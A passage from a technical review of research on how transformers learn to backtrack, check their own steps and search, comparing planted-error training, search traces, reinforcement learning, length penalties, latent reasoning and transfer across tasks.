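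The evidence therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the kind of error. Training a model from scratch on billions of tokens of multiplication with planted miscalculations would be a cleaner test. The closest experiment is in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), where Altabaa, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to solve networks of arithmetic modulo 23. During training, they randomly corrupted its internal state so that it would learn to repair errors. The model trained on networks with up to 32 quantities and also solved much larger ones perfectly. But it doesn't write out its corrections. The design also included three other changes meant to help with larger problems, so the result doesn't show how much the corruption contributed.

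### A token that rejects a step

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in Countdown solutions. Their method, Self-Backtracking, fine-tunes pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Half of the 500,000 training examples are correct solutions. The other half end with a wrong step followed by a special backtrack token. The planted errors are wrong turns in the search, false equations and numbers that aren't available, in the ratio 1:2:2. As in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the loss excludes the errors.

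When the 1-billion-parameter model always chose its most likely token, it solved 28.9% of problems with familiar targets, compared with 28.6% for a model trained only on correct solutions. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than its solution-only counterpart, at 27.6% against 34.0%. These results aren't surprising, because the training examples end at the backtrack token, so they never show what to write next.

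The smaller model's accuracy rose to 73.5% when an outside program drew 32 continuations, retried some of the rejected ones from one step back, and chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Most of the gain didn't require going back, since the model solved 66.7% with only eight continuations and no retries. The token seems to help mainly by filtering out bad answers, and these results don't show that the model can repair an error within its own text.

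### Small transformers that check their own steps

Yu avoided the mismatch between planted errors and a model's own by training models to check their own steps. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and learned multiplication and 9×9 Sudoku from scratch. Each model then attempted its training problems, a program marked every step as right or wrong, and the model learned to predict those marks.

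When the model rejects a step, an outside program removes it from the input and the model tries again from the same state. The model therefore can't copy the rejected step, although it may make the same mistake again. Yu chose this design because small models struggled to learn to correct wrong steps, and gained little from trying.

Yu proves a simple condition for when this kind of checking helps. Suppose the model proposes a right step with probability μ, rejects a right step with probability *e*₋, and accepts a wrong step with probability *e*₊. If it keeps trying until it accepts a step, that step is right with probability

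μ(1 − *e*₋) / [μ(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − μ)*e*₊]

Suppose a proposed step is correct with probability μ, and the model rejects correct steps at rate *e*₋ and accepts wrong ones at rate *e*₊. The chance that an accepted step is correct is at least μ when *e*₋ + *e*₊ ≤ 1. The two rates add up to 1 if the model accepts and rejects steps at random, so any checker that does better than chance should help. For example, if μ is 80%, *e*₋ is 10% and *e*₊ is 30%, each accepted step is right about 92% of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of a correct solution rises from 11% to 45%.

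The table gives accuracy on the harder of two sets of problems like those in training. The harder set has multiplication problems with numbers of six to eight digits and Sudoku boards with 36 to 53 empty cells. The multiplication models gave one mark per step, and the Sudoku models marked each cell.

| Model | Not trained to check | Trained to check, but not checking | Checks and retries | Can also go back a step |
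|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M | 2.0% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 35.5% |
| Multiplication, 4M | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 53.0% |
| Multiplication, 16M | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| Sudoku, 4M | 3.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| Sudoku, 16M | 48.8% | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% |

Checking and retrying helped every model in the table except the smallest. That model rejected 37.6% of right steps and accepted 3.8% of wrong ones. These rates add up to 41%, so accuracy should have improved under the condition, but it fell by 8 points. The proof assumes unlimited attempts that all have the same chance of success. In the tests, the model checked steps without randomness, so if it rejected a right step once, it would reject that step every time and might keep trying until it accepted a wrong one.

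Going back to an earlier state helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. In the version that allows this, the program returns to the previous state after four steps from the current one are rejected. An earlier error in Sudoku often shows up as a clash on the board, but the state in multiplication contains only the numbers still to be multiplied and the running total, so a wrong total looks just like a right one.

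Learning to check also helped some models even when they didn't check during the test. The smallest multiplication model improved from 2.0% to 52.7%. Extra training on the worked solutions can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained on the same solutions with more detailed marks reached only 2.2%. Learning to recognise errors may have led the model to make fewer of them, which may also explain Qwen's gain in Sudoku.

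On these problems, the 16-million-parameter multiplication model caught nearly all of its own errors, accepting only 1.4% of its wrong steps. Qwen recognised 78% of its own errors in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. One plausible reason for the difference is that the multiplication model was trained on its own errors. Another is that it practised judging every step, whereas Qwen's training data contained a written judgement only after an error. The skill didn't extend to numbers with nine or ten digits, where the multiplication model rejected 86% of its correct steps and solved about 1% of the problems.

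Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved accuracy mostly on problems like those in training. For problems harder than any in training, only 8 of 42 results improved by at least one point. GRPO also changed how the models checked their steps. In a 4-million-parameter multiplication model with detailed marks, rejections of correct steps fell from 25.1% to 5.0%, but acceptances of wrong steps rose from 3.3% to 24.2%. Accuracy with checking and retrying rose from 47.6% to 64.3%, but after GRPO the model reached 63.0% without checking, so most of the gain came from proposing better steps.

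Yu then fixed the checker's error rates to see when reinforcement learning would encourage a model to check. Checking was optional, and the rate of wrong acceptances was always 10%. The model learned to check 59.8% of its steps when the rate of wrong rejections was also 10%, but stopped checking entirely when that rate was 40%.

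## Search copied from traces and search learned from reward

Most of the search models described so far began by copying a solver, even when reinforcement learning came later, so it is hard to tell whether they would have turned back without examples. Two papers from 2026 study the two cases separately, using trees that the model has to explore step by step. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, trained transformers from scratch to copy search algorithms. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from reward alone. (Tong Yang, the first author, is not the Yang of the Self-Backtracking experiments.)

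### An unknown tree with noisy values

In the main task of Kim and colleagues, a few leaves of a tree carry rewards, and the searcher has to find the best one. It starts at the root and at each step picks any state it has discovered but not yet visited. The environment then reveals that state's children and an estimate of its value. The true value is the average reward at the end of random walks from the state down to a leaf, and the estimate is noisy because it comes from only a few walks. A typical tree has two children per state, a depth of six and eight rewarded leaves out of 64. The searcher gets 50 steps, too few to visit all 126 states below the root.

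One of their printed traces, from a tree with three children per state, begins as shown below. The numbers in a state's name give the branch taken at each level.

```
visits   value   chosen from
2        0.00    0  1  2
0        0.00    0  1  2-0 2-1 2-2
0-2      0.00    1  2-0 2-1 2-2  0-0 0-1 0-2
0-0      0.40    1  2-0 2-1 2-2  0-0 0-1  0-2-0 0-2-1 0-2-2
0-0-1    1.00    1  2-0 2-1 2-2  0-1  0-2-0 0-2-1 0-2-2  0-0-0 0-0-1 0-0-2
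```

In the fourth line, the search moves from 0-2 to 0-0 without trying any of 0-2's children, so it hasn't established that 0-2 is a dead end. State 0 also had a value of 0.00, yet the reward of 1.00 lay below it. Leaving a branch in this task is therefore a guess based on weak evidence, unlike in Sudoku, where a contradiction proves that a branch has failed.

Kim and colleagues imitated six algorithms. Two choose directly from the unvisited states. One picks at random, and the other, greedy leaf sampling, picks a state whose parent has the highest value. The other four start at the root for every choice and walk down the tree until they reach an unvisited state. At each level, one goes to a random child, one to the least visited child, one to the child with the highest total value below it, and one to the child with the best UCT score. UCT, a rule from game-playing programs, adds a bonus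 to the average value of rarely visited children so that a few unlucky estimates do not permanently rule out a branch.

### Weights set by hand and weights learned from traces

Kim and colleagues first proved that transformers can carry out these algorithms exactly, by writing down suitable weights. Greedy leaf sampling takes three layers:

1. The first layer marks each state in the trace as either visited or merely listed as a child.
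2. The second layer copies the parent's value to every unvisited state and gives visited states a negative score.
3. The third layer collects the scores, and the highest one determines the next state.

The algorithms that walk down from the root take 12 layers. These layers sum the visits and values for each state, look up the children of the current state and write out the walk one state at a time. The proofs use an idealised transformer, in which attention goes entirely to the best match and the feed-forward layers can compute any function. The network also needs separate storage for every state, so its width grows with the number of steps allowed.

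Kim and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 20,000 traces from 200 problems. On new trees and small mazes, the models performed about as well as the algorithms they had copied, as measured by how often they found the best reward, how soon they found it and how far they jumped between states.

The models' individual choices matched the original algorithms less closely. Kim and colleagues gave each model and the algorithm it imitated the same partly finished searches and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next state. These agreed closely for algorithms that choose directly from the unvisited states, but much less for those that walk down from the root. As with Searchformer, similar results don't show that a model is running the same algorithm.

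Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the training traces leave out the walk from the root, so the model has to work out the whole walk before writing a single choice. The other is that some of these algorithms are random. Randomness alone is a weak explanation, because a model that copied a random algorithm well would learn its probabilities, and the models did copy purely random leaf sampling well. The missing walk is a more convincing explanation, especially since the model with hand-set weights for these algorithms writes out the walk.

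The trace format also makes the task easier by listing all the unvisited states with index numbers at every step, so the model only has to choose a number. The hand-set weights work from a harder format that lists only the new children, so the network must work out which states remain. With the full list, even a model that chose at random would leave every exhausted branch, because the list would contain no more states from it. The experiment therefore tests which branch a model chooses, but not whether it can keep track of the states it has visited. Keeping track was the main difficulty for the tree-listing models of Phua and colleagues.

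The trained models handled somewhat longer searches and different mazes, but their performance fell as the test conditions differed more from training, and deeper trees were the hardest change. Pretraining on human text did not teach the language model Qwen3-8B to search well. It did about as well as random leaf sampling, and did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### A hidden goal and a single reward

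In Yang and colleagues' task, the model searches a tree with no values to guide it. Each node has either *k* children or none, and one leaf is the goal. The model can move down to a chosen child or up to the parent. After each move, it receives the name of the node it has reached and the node's type (inner node, wrong leaf or goal). The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The episode ends immediately without a reward if the model goes up from the root, goes down from a leaf, or repeats a move it has already made from the same node. If the model goes up from a node before searching everything below it, it can never return, because that would repeat a move from the parent. A strategy that always finds the goal must therefore finish each branch before leaving it, which makes it a depth-first search.

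### Two attention heads on a tree of depth two

The transformer has a single attention layer with two heads. An attention head looks up relevant earlier entries in the input and averages their contents. Here each entry records one move's starting node, the action, the node reached and that node's label.

Head 1 attends to earlier moves made from the current node and lowers the scores of those actions. If there are none, it changes nothing. Head 2 attends to entries with the same label as the current node. At an inner node it lowers the score for going up, and at a wrong leaf it raises that score.

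An example with small round numbers shows how the heads work together. Each inner node has two children. The root R has children A and B, A has leaves A1 and A2, and the goal is B1, the first leaf under B. At an inner node, Head 2 adds 5 to each downward move and subtracts 10 from "up". At a wrong leaf, it subtracts 5 from each downward move and adds 10 to "up". Head 1 divides a total penalty of 60 equally among the moves already tried from the current node.

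```
step  at   down 1  down 2   up    move
1     R      5       5     -10    down 1 (a tie, broken at random)
2     A      5       5     -10    down 1 (a tie)
3     A1    -5      -5      10    up
4     A    -55       5     -10    down 2
5     A2    -5      -5      10    up
6     A    -25     -25     -10    up
7     R    -55       5     -10    down 2
8     B      5       5     -10    down 1 (a tie), reaching the goal
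```

The model turns back for two reasons. At steps 3 and 5, Head 2 finds the label of a wrong leaf and raises the score for "up". At step 6, the model is at an inner node, where Head 2 still lowers the score for "up". The model chooses "up" there only because Head 1 has lowered the scores for both downward moves even further. Like the network of Ma and Sojoudi, the model has no separate test for an exhausted branch. With these numbers, the probability of a wrong move at any step is below one in a million.

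The penalty has to be large because Head 1 averages over earlier attempts. After one attempt, the tried move receives the full −60, but after two attempts each receives only −30. When nodes have more children, the penalty can be divided among more tried moves, so its total has to grow with *k*.

### What the proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce such weights starting from zero, without any example searches. Training begins on trees of depth one, where the model learns to leave wrong leaves and avoid repeated moves. Its success rate on these trees can get as close to 100% as desired. But on trees of depth *l*, the success rate is at most about 1/*k*^(*l*−1), because the model never backtracks out of the first inner node it enters.

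The same small tree shows why. After training at depth one, trying a move lowers its score but raises the other moves' scores by nearly the same total amount. Suppose trying either "down 1" or "down 2" subtracts 30 from its own score and adds 30 to the other's. At step 4 the model still correctly chooses "down 2", with a score of 35. By step 6 it has tried both, and the effects cancel. Both downward moves score 5 and "up" scores −10, so the model repeats a downward move and the episode ends. Training at depth one could not have exposed this fault, because the only inner node in a depth-one tree is the root, and going up from the root is never right.

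A second stage on trees of depth two corrects the balance. The model then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any such tree up to a maximum depth *L*, for a chosen small error ε. *L* is fixed in advance, and the accuracy required in training rises with it. (The paper's main text attributes the failure at depth two to the weights that respond to labels. Its appendix attributes it to the weights that respond to earlier actions, which fits the second stage better, since that stage trains only those weights.)

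Starting with shallow trees matters because the reward is rare on deep ones. With three children per node, an untrained model that picks among the four actions at random finds the goal in about 28% of trees of depth one, 8% at depth two and less than 1% at depth four. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a related class of problems, training directly on long solutions takes exponentially many samples, while lengthening them gradually takes polynomially many. The proof starts from a pretrained model that already gives each possible next step a reasonable chance.

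The proof of Yang and colleagues depends on several other simplifications:

- Every node and label has its own separate direction in the input, so the network never confuses two of them.
- Training uses the exact average over all trees and searches, instead of a sample.
- The number of children is large, and the goal is equally likely to be at any leaf of the training trees.
- The wiring lets Head 1 compare only nodes and read only actions, while Head 2 compares and reads only labels.

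Of these, the wiring matters most for judging what the model learned, because it partly fixes how the work is divided between the heads. Training determines what each head matches and how the result affects the scores.

Simulations with three children per node broadly agreed with the theory on trees up to depth four. They used the same wiring as the theory but sampled searches instead of using exact averages. The second stage took 49,600 updates of 256 searches each, or about 12.7 million searches of trees with nine leaves.

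Yang and colleagues also consider a reward that shrinks with each step. If the goal is equally likely to be under every child, this changes nothing, because all strategies that always succeed take the same number of steps on average. If some children are more likely than others, the best strategy is still depth-first search, which backtracks, but it tries the most likely child first. The model learned this order in the simulations, although the proof about training covers only equally likely children.

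### When training favours turning back

The proof shows that a transformer can learn to backtrack without human text, a solver's traces or any reward for backtracking itself. That makes it more plausible that reward could produce backtracking in other models too. But the environment makes backtracking much easier to learn. It provides a move to the parent node, carries it out and records the result. It also labels every wrong leaf, so the model never has to recognise a dead end. Because a repeated move ends the episode, careful search has a large advantage over moving at random. If repeats were allowed, a model that moved at random could also find many goals in a small tree, and the reward would favour depth-first search much less.

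The model also can't miscalculate or misrecord a result, because every entry in its history is true. Its returns are like the solver leaving a failed branch in Countdown, and the proof doesn't apply to self-correction.

Reward can also train a model not to turn back. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two chains of nodes, in which the model has to name the end of the chain that contains a given node. The chains have no branches, so stepping back gains nothing. A model that mostly steps backward can still earn nearly the full reward, because its occasional forward steps eventually take it to the correct end. But they prove that training on the final answer alone leads to a model that only steps forward, provided it starts with a slight preference for that direction and some of the problems are easy.

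Even on branching graphs, training can find a method without backtracking. Saparov and colleagues found that transformers they had trained to search without writing anything out worked on every node at once, with each layer enlarging the set of nodes known to be reachable from each one. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, likewise found that transformers learn a parallel method for deciding whether two nodes are connected, if most training graphs are small enough for the network's depth. With too many larger graphs, the models learn a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. In both studies the input contained the whole graph, so the model had no position to return from. By contrast, the searcher in Yang and colleagues' study sees one node at a time and can reach another branch only by going back up.

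## What shortening a trace does to backtracking

In the extreme case of trace shortening, a transformer searches a whole graph at once inside its layers and writes no trace. Milder forms keep part of the trace. Some of these forms change the search, while others change only how much of it the model writes down.

### Six ways to shorten a trace

In the delivery robot's map, A* visits the dead end E before it takes the road through D. Keeping only the shortest successful samples, as was done for Searchformer, favours runs with fewer such detours. If those samples are complete, they still record every branch the search entered, so the model doesn't have to work out extra steps without writing them down, but it sees fewer failures to learn from. A more efficient algorithm also avoids some wrong turns, though each remaining choice may be harder to make.

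The deletions used for Dualformer can remove the visit to E from the trace. The model then has to work out internally that E led nowhere if it is to continue as A* would. Skipping the last step of each Countdown branch leaves the backtrack in the trace but removes the written reason for it. Removing the whole trace removes all information about failed branches, so the model has to do any search it needs before it writes the first step of its answer.

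A model rewarded for shorter traces can produce them by choosing better branches, leaving lines out, or giving up sooner, and the reward doesn't specify which.

| Operation | Task | Change in length | Change in accuracy | Backtracking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shortest success (Searchformer) | Sokoban | 26.8% shorter than A*, optimal answers only | 90.8% to 93.7% | Not measured |
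| Delete records (Dualformer, slow mode) | 30×30 mazes | 44.5% fewer tokens | 93.3% to 97.6% | Still lists cells off the route; visits often unwritten |
| Skip the last step | Countdown | Final calculations unwritten | 102 to 124 of 200 solved | Still moves between branches |
| Use a more efficient algorithm | Shortest paths | 58 to 33 steps | Lower | Less work to redo; the task has no dead ends |
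| Reward success and brevity (APA) | Countdown | 75.0 to 64.7 states | 51.3% to 56.5% | Not measured separately |
| Remove the trace | 30×30 mazes | No trace left | 70.2% to 19.3% | None in the text |

### When the longer trace teaches better

Most of these changes raised accuracy, but in the shortest-path experiment models learned better from the longer, depth-first traces. These results are compatible if accuracy depends on how hard each next token is to predict from the text so far. Dualformer's deletions removed records that the model could apparently do without, and the skipped Countdown step was a small calculation. Leaving these out did little harm and freed tokens for the rest of the search. The efficient shortest-path traces had fewer steps, but each step was usually harder to predict, and repeating the traces didn't help.

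A more efficient search algorithm can produce better training traces. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) found that language models fine-tuned on A\* traces wrote more correct and more efficient logical proofs than models fine-tuned on traces from Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches without an estimate of the remaining cost.

### How many backtracks to demonstrate

Another way to shorten demonstrations is to include fewer failed branches. Cai and colleagues did this in their experiment with fixed numbers of backtracks, using a solver's search tree. After each wrong branch, a demonstration returns to the last valid decision, and it ends with the correct path. These are the Countdown results for Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning:

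| Backtracks per demonstration | Solved | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 109 |
| 1 | 69.7% | 796 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 883 |
| 3 | 32.4% | 745 |
| No demonstrations, reinforcement learning only | 47.9% | 442 |

The token counts are surprising because a printed demonstration with one backtrack is well under 200 tokens long. The counts probably describe the models' answers after reinforcement learning. If so, one demonstrated backtrack was enough for the models to learn to backtrack, and reinforcement learning then taught them to search for much longer.

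The model trained on demonstrations without backtracks did worse than the model given no demonstrations. The latter sometimes retried calculations in an unstructured way during reinforcement learning, and training on solutions without backtracks may have suppressed that behavior. This is some of the best evidence that shortening can remove backtracking rather than make it unnecessary, but it comes from a pretrained model. The demonstrations also use phrases such as "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", so they may have drawn on patterns learned from human prose.

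Solutions without backtracks worked best on ARC-1D, an easier task in which the model infers a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. The same model scored 90.1% with no backtracks in its demonstrations and 84.8% with three. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more demonstrated backtracks, but three tasks are weak evidence for a trend, especially since their Sudoku results were erratic.

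They also tried school and competition maths, where no solver can supply a search tree. A larger language model rewrote worked solutions to include one error and its correction. A model with half a billion parameters scored 25.7% when trained on these and 20.8% when trained on the original solutions. Part of the gain may come from the larger model's wording, since the original solutions were not reworded for the comparison.

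### Search in hidden states

A model may search without writing the search out. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained small transformers from scratch on chains of statements of the form "A is B". Given a starting word and two candidates, the model must pick the candidate that the chain reaches. Some versions wrote out the shortest proof before answering. Others fed six hidden vectors back into the network, one after another, and then answered without writing any steps.

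All the models trained on chains of three to six links. On chains of seven to twelve, the versions with hidden steps did best and the version that wrote proofs did worst. The proof-writing model chose its first link largely by counting how many connections the neighbouring words had. A shortest proof contains no failed branches, so the model had no example of going back after a bad first link.

Cheng and Zhang tested the hidden search by changing which candidate a chain reached and copying one hidden vector from the altered problem into the original. Copying an early vector could flip the answer when the change was near the start of the chain, but only later vectors could when it was further along. This is good evidence that the model works outward from the starting word, although one hidden step can cover more than one link. Such a search follows many branches at once and never has to return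 to one, so it replaces backtracking rather than doing it silently. The comparison doesn't show how a model trained on complete written searches would have done.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) reports behavior closer to revising an answer. Cui and Ye studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. On 260 multiple-choice questions, they recorded its leading answer after each of 30 repetitions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three repetitions and then switched permanently to another. Its answers in these cases were 34% more accurate than in the rest.

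Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. If the 34% is a relative difference, the cases without a switch were right about 39% of the time, so the test was hard for the model whether or not it switched. Switching may not have caused the higher accuracy, because the two groups may contain different questions. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so the chance rate should be 33%. The pattern is still strong, and it fits a first guess based on word association that further computation overrides. The measurements don't show the model returning to an earlier state.

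Huginn didn't learn hidden revision from search traces. According to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), its developers trained it on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code, so we can't use it to tell whether hidden revision arises without human prose. They also varied the number of repetitions at random, which is why its intermediate states can be read as answers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little sign of structured hidden reasoning when Huginn did arithmetic, which is evidence against a general hidden search in this model.

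### What length penalties remove

Most recent work on shortening concerns pretrained reasoning models, which write long solutions that repeatedly check and reconsider earlier steps. To shorten these solutions, developers often add a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. Whether this removes useful checking or only repetition seems to depend on how repetitive the solutions were and how strong the penalty is.

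*Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effect of a length penalty during training. At first, the shorter of several answers to the same problem was more likely to be right, so some of the text was unnecessary. That advantage shrank towards zero as the penalty continued. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning gave 70.6% accuracy at about 6,000 tokens per answer across seven maths benchmarks. One common length penalty cut answers to about 4,000 tokens and accuracy to 64.4%. Giving extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group, a method similar to Searchformer's filter but gentler, produced 71.7% accuracy at about 5,100 tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to the loss of useful reasoning, but they measured only length and accuracy, not how much the model checked its work.

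A length penalty does the most damage when the solutions contain little repetition to begin with. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model whose answers to school maths problems averaged only 78 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, answers averaged 29 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss of accuracy.

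Other researchers have labelled what disappears, sentence by sentence. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared a distilled reasoning model with three versions trained for shorter answers:

| Model | Tokens per answer | Tokens spent checking | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% |
| A&Z | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% |
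| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% |

Checking shrank faster than the rest of the text in all three. *PACE* (2026) reports a similar fall under another method, with the share of verification dropping from 14.0% to 9.8% and that of reflection from 18.5% to 13.6%. It attributes the fall to the removal of redundant self-correction, but the shares alone can't establish this, since cutting useful checks would lower them too. Checking can also decrease while its share stays stable. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), training models to predict their own confidence shortened answers by 10% to 19% on average and left the mix of activities nearly unchanged, so the number of tokens used for checking must still have fallen.

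Counting how often a model recovers after it has gone wrong is more informative. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how many solutions that state a wrong answer partway through end with the right one. They attribute the poor results of a model trained with a bonus for brevity to its weak ability to recover. That model scored 58.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 61.8% without the bonus. But it scored half a point higher on the 2025 competition, and its average over four benchmarks was almost the same, so it is far from clear that the bonus did harm.

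Recovery is worth measuring separately because a solution without errors doesn't need it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that self-correction made only a modest difference across all solutions to visual reasoning problems, but was strongly associated with success after a failure. The same word can mark a useful check or a wasted one. In one solution examined in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two early uses of "Wait" led to corrections, while a late one reopened a settled step and used about 700 tokens.

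In theory, a length penalty can even teach backtracking. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyses a very simple model that chooses each move from the previous one alone. The model searches from a fork with *W* branches, each with *K* stages, and every stage has *L* parallel links. Shortest paths contain no return trips, so training on them teaches the model only to go forward. At each step on its way out of a wrong branch, it has one link back toward the fork and *L* links that lead deeper again. Its expected search time therefore grows like *WL*^*K*, compared with *WK* after reinforcement learning with a length penalty. For *L* = 5 and *K* = 10, *L*^*K* is nearly ten million.

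Every attempt in that setting continues until it reaches the target, so attempts differ only in length. The model can shorten them only by leaving wrong branches sooner. A real model can also shorten its answer by stopping early and guessing.

### Forcing a model into a dead end

A shorter trace can mean that the model takes fewer wrong turns, that it takes them without writing them down, or that it can no longer recover from them. Ordinary test problems don't distinguish these cases well, because a model that chooses good branches rarely needs to backtrack and can score highly even if it has lost the ability.

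A better test would start the model in a dead end. A solver can find one in Countdown, Sudoku or Sokoban, and the test could then run as follows:

1. Pick problems that both the original model and the shortened one can solve.
2. Write the start of a search, in each model's own format, that has just entered a dead end.
3. Let each model continue, and record whether it leaves, how much it writes first, and whether it solves the problem.
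4. Repeat from a similar state that does lead to a solution, with the same number of tokens left.

For example, in the earlier Countdown game with 96, 11, 78 and 22, computing 96−78=18 and 22−11=11 leaves 18 and 11, which can't make the target of 16.

| Reason for the shorter trace | Likely behaviour from 18 and 11 |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrong turns | Writes 7 and 29, goes back and solves the problem |
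| Unwritten wrong turns | Goes back at once and solves the problem |
| Lost ability to recover | Stops, or writes a false equation such as 18−11=16 |

Making the dead ends deeper would further test the second possibility. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, so a model that judges branches silently should become less reliable when the contradiction is many steps away. A model that still writes out its failed branches should be affected less.

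The fourth step checks whether the model fails for a reason unrelated to backtracking. The opening may be unlike anything the model would write, as with the hinted traces of Moon and colleagues, and that alone could make the model fail. If it also fails from the solvable state, we can conclude little about backtracking from the result.

Recovery from a bad opening also depends on who wrote it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and other disruptions into the reasoning of nine pretrained models. The models usually recovered, although some disruptions more than tripled the reasoning's length. But the study used only problems that every model had already solved, and another program wrote the wrong steps. *Re²* (2026) instead had models continue from the start of their own wrong answers,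 and for most of these, the first 20% was enough to lower accuracy significantly.

A fair version of the dead-end test would therefore include branches that the model entered itself. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows one way to keep such a comparison fair. It uses only questions that every model has answered both correctly and incorrectly, and truncates a wrong answer from each model at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Each model then continues its own truncated answer 32 times from each point. For search traces, a solver could also mark the line at which the branch became hopeless, so that the test measures how long the model takes to leave the branch after that line.

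## Transfer, compared with reflection learned from human prose

A model that leaves dead ends in Countdown may have learned how to search, or only how Countdown searches usually go. Testing it on problems less and less like its training problems can help to tell which. Four levels of transfer are useful here:

1. New instances are fresh problems of the same kind and size, such as a Countdown game with other numbers.
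2. Harder or larger instances follow the same rules but need longer solutions.
3. A different search order or error type keeps the task but changes what the model has to do in it. For example, a model trained on planted errors may have to correct its own.
4. A different task has other rules, as when a model trained on mazes has to solve Sudoku.

Reflection learned from human writing seems to reach the fourth level, since "wait, that's wrong" can follow a sum, a program or a trivia answer.

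### How far machine-made traces carry

| Level | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Countdown search traces | 51% solved with new numbers, 49% with held-out targets |
| New instances | Depth-first Sudoku traces | 98.9% solved |
| Larger instances | Word problems with retry data, up to 15 operations | 94% solved at 23 operations, against 78% without retry data |
| Larger instances | Multiplication with self-checking, up to eight digits | About 1% solved at nine or ten digits |
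| Larger instances | Written 3-SAT searches | Weak on unfamiliar numbers of variables |
| Other error type | Word problems with later steps as fake errors | 91% solved, against 78% without retry data |
| Other error type | Planted errors, pretrained models | Own errors corrected much less often than planted ones |
| Other search order | Countdown search traces | No direct test |
| Different task | Any search traces | No test of backtracking |

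The results are solid for new instances, mixed for larger ones and limited beyond that. The fake-error result shows only a small transfer between error types, because the fake errors and the model's own mistakes both consist of naming a quantity too early. Dualformer failed on mazes with fewer walls than those it had trained on, so size isn't the only thing that matters at the second level.

Even good accuracy on unfamiliar problems wouldn't prove that a search skill had transferred. Valmeekam and colleagues tested their models on several unfamiliar types of maze. Among models trained on mazes in the style of Lehnert and colleagues, the version trained on traces of unrelated mazes was more accurate on every type than the version trained on matching traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) adds that accuracy was high when the training traces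 were all correct or all came from unrelated mazes, and dipped when the data mixed the two. The models trained only on mismatched traces can't have carried over to new mazes a search learned from matching ones.

### Countdown searches in another order

Zhang and colleagues trained 54 transformers from scratch on Countdown traces. A third of the models learned from breadth-first traces, a third from depth-first traces and a third from an even mixture. In the depth-first traces, 18% of the moves between nodes go back up the tree, compared with 5% in the breadth-first ones. These are the average accuracies on three test sets, each named after the search that produced its reference traces:

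| Training traces | Breadth-first set | Mixed set | Depth-first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 47.4% | 47.0% | 45.1% |
| Depth-first | 51.3% | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Mixture | 51.8% | 52.1% | 51.1% |

The breadth-first models do worst on the depth-first set (top row), but this doesn't establish a failure to transfer, because the models never see the reference traces, according to the paper's appendix. Each model receives only the numbers and the target, runs its own search, and gets credit for a correct answer. The problems in all three sets are drawn in the same way. On freshly generated problems, one of the breadth-first models solved between 49% and 51%, whichever search had produced the hidden reference trace.

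The breadth-first models had also trained on all 2,000 problems in the breadth-first test set, and the depth-first models on all 2,000 in the depth-first test set. Two small effects are enough to explain the drops. Suppose that the depth-first set is 1.3 points harder and that having trained on a set's problems adds 1 point. From the breadth-first set to the depth-first set, the breadth-first models would then lose 2.3 points and the depth-first models 0.3, which matches the observed drops.

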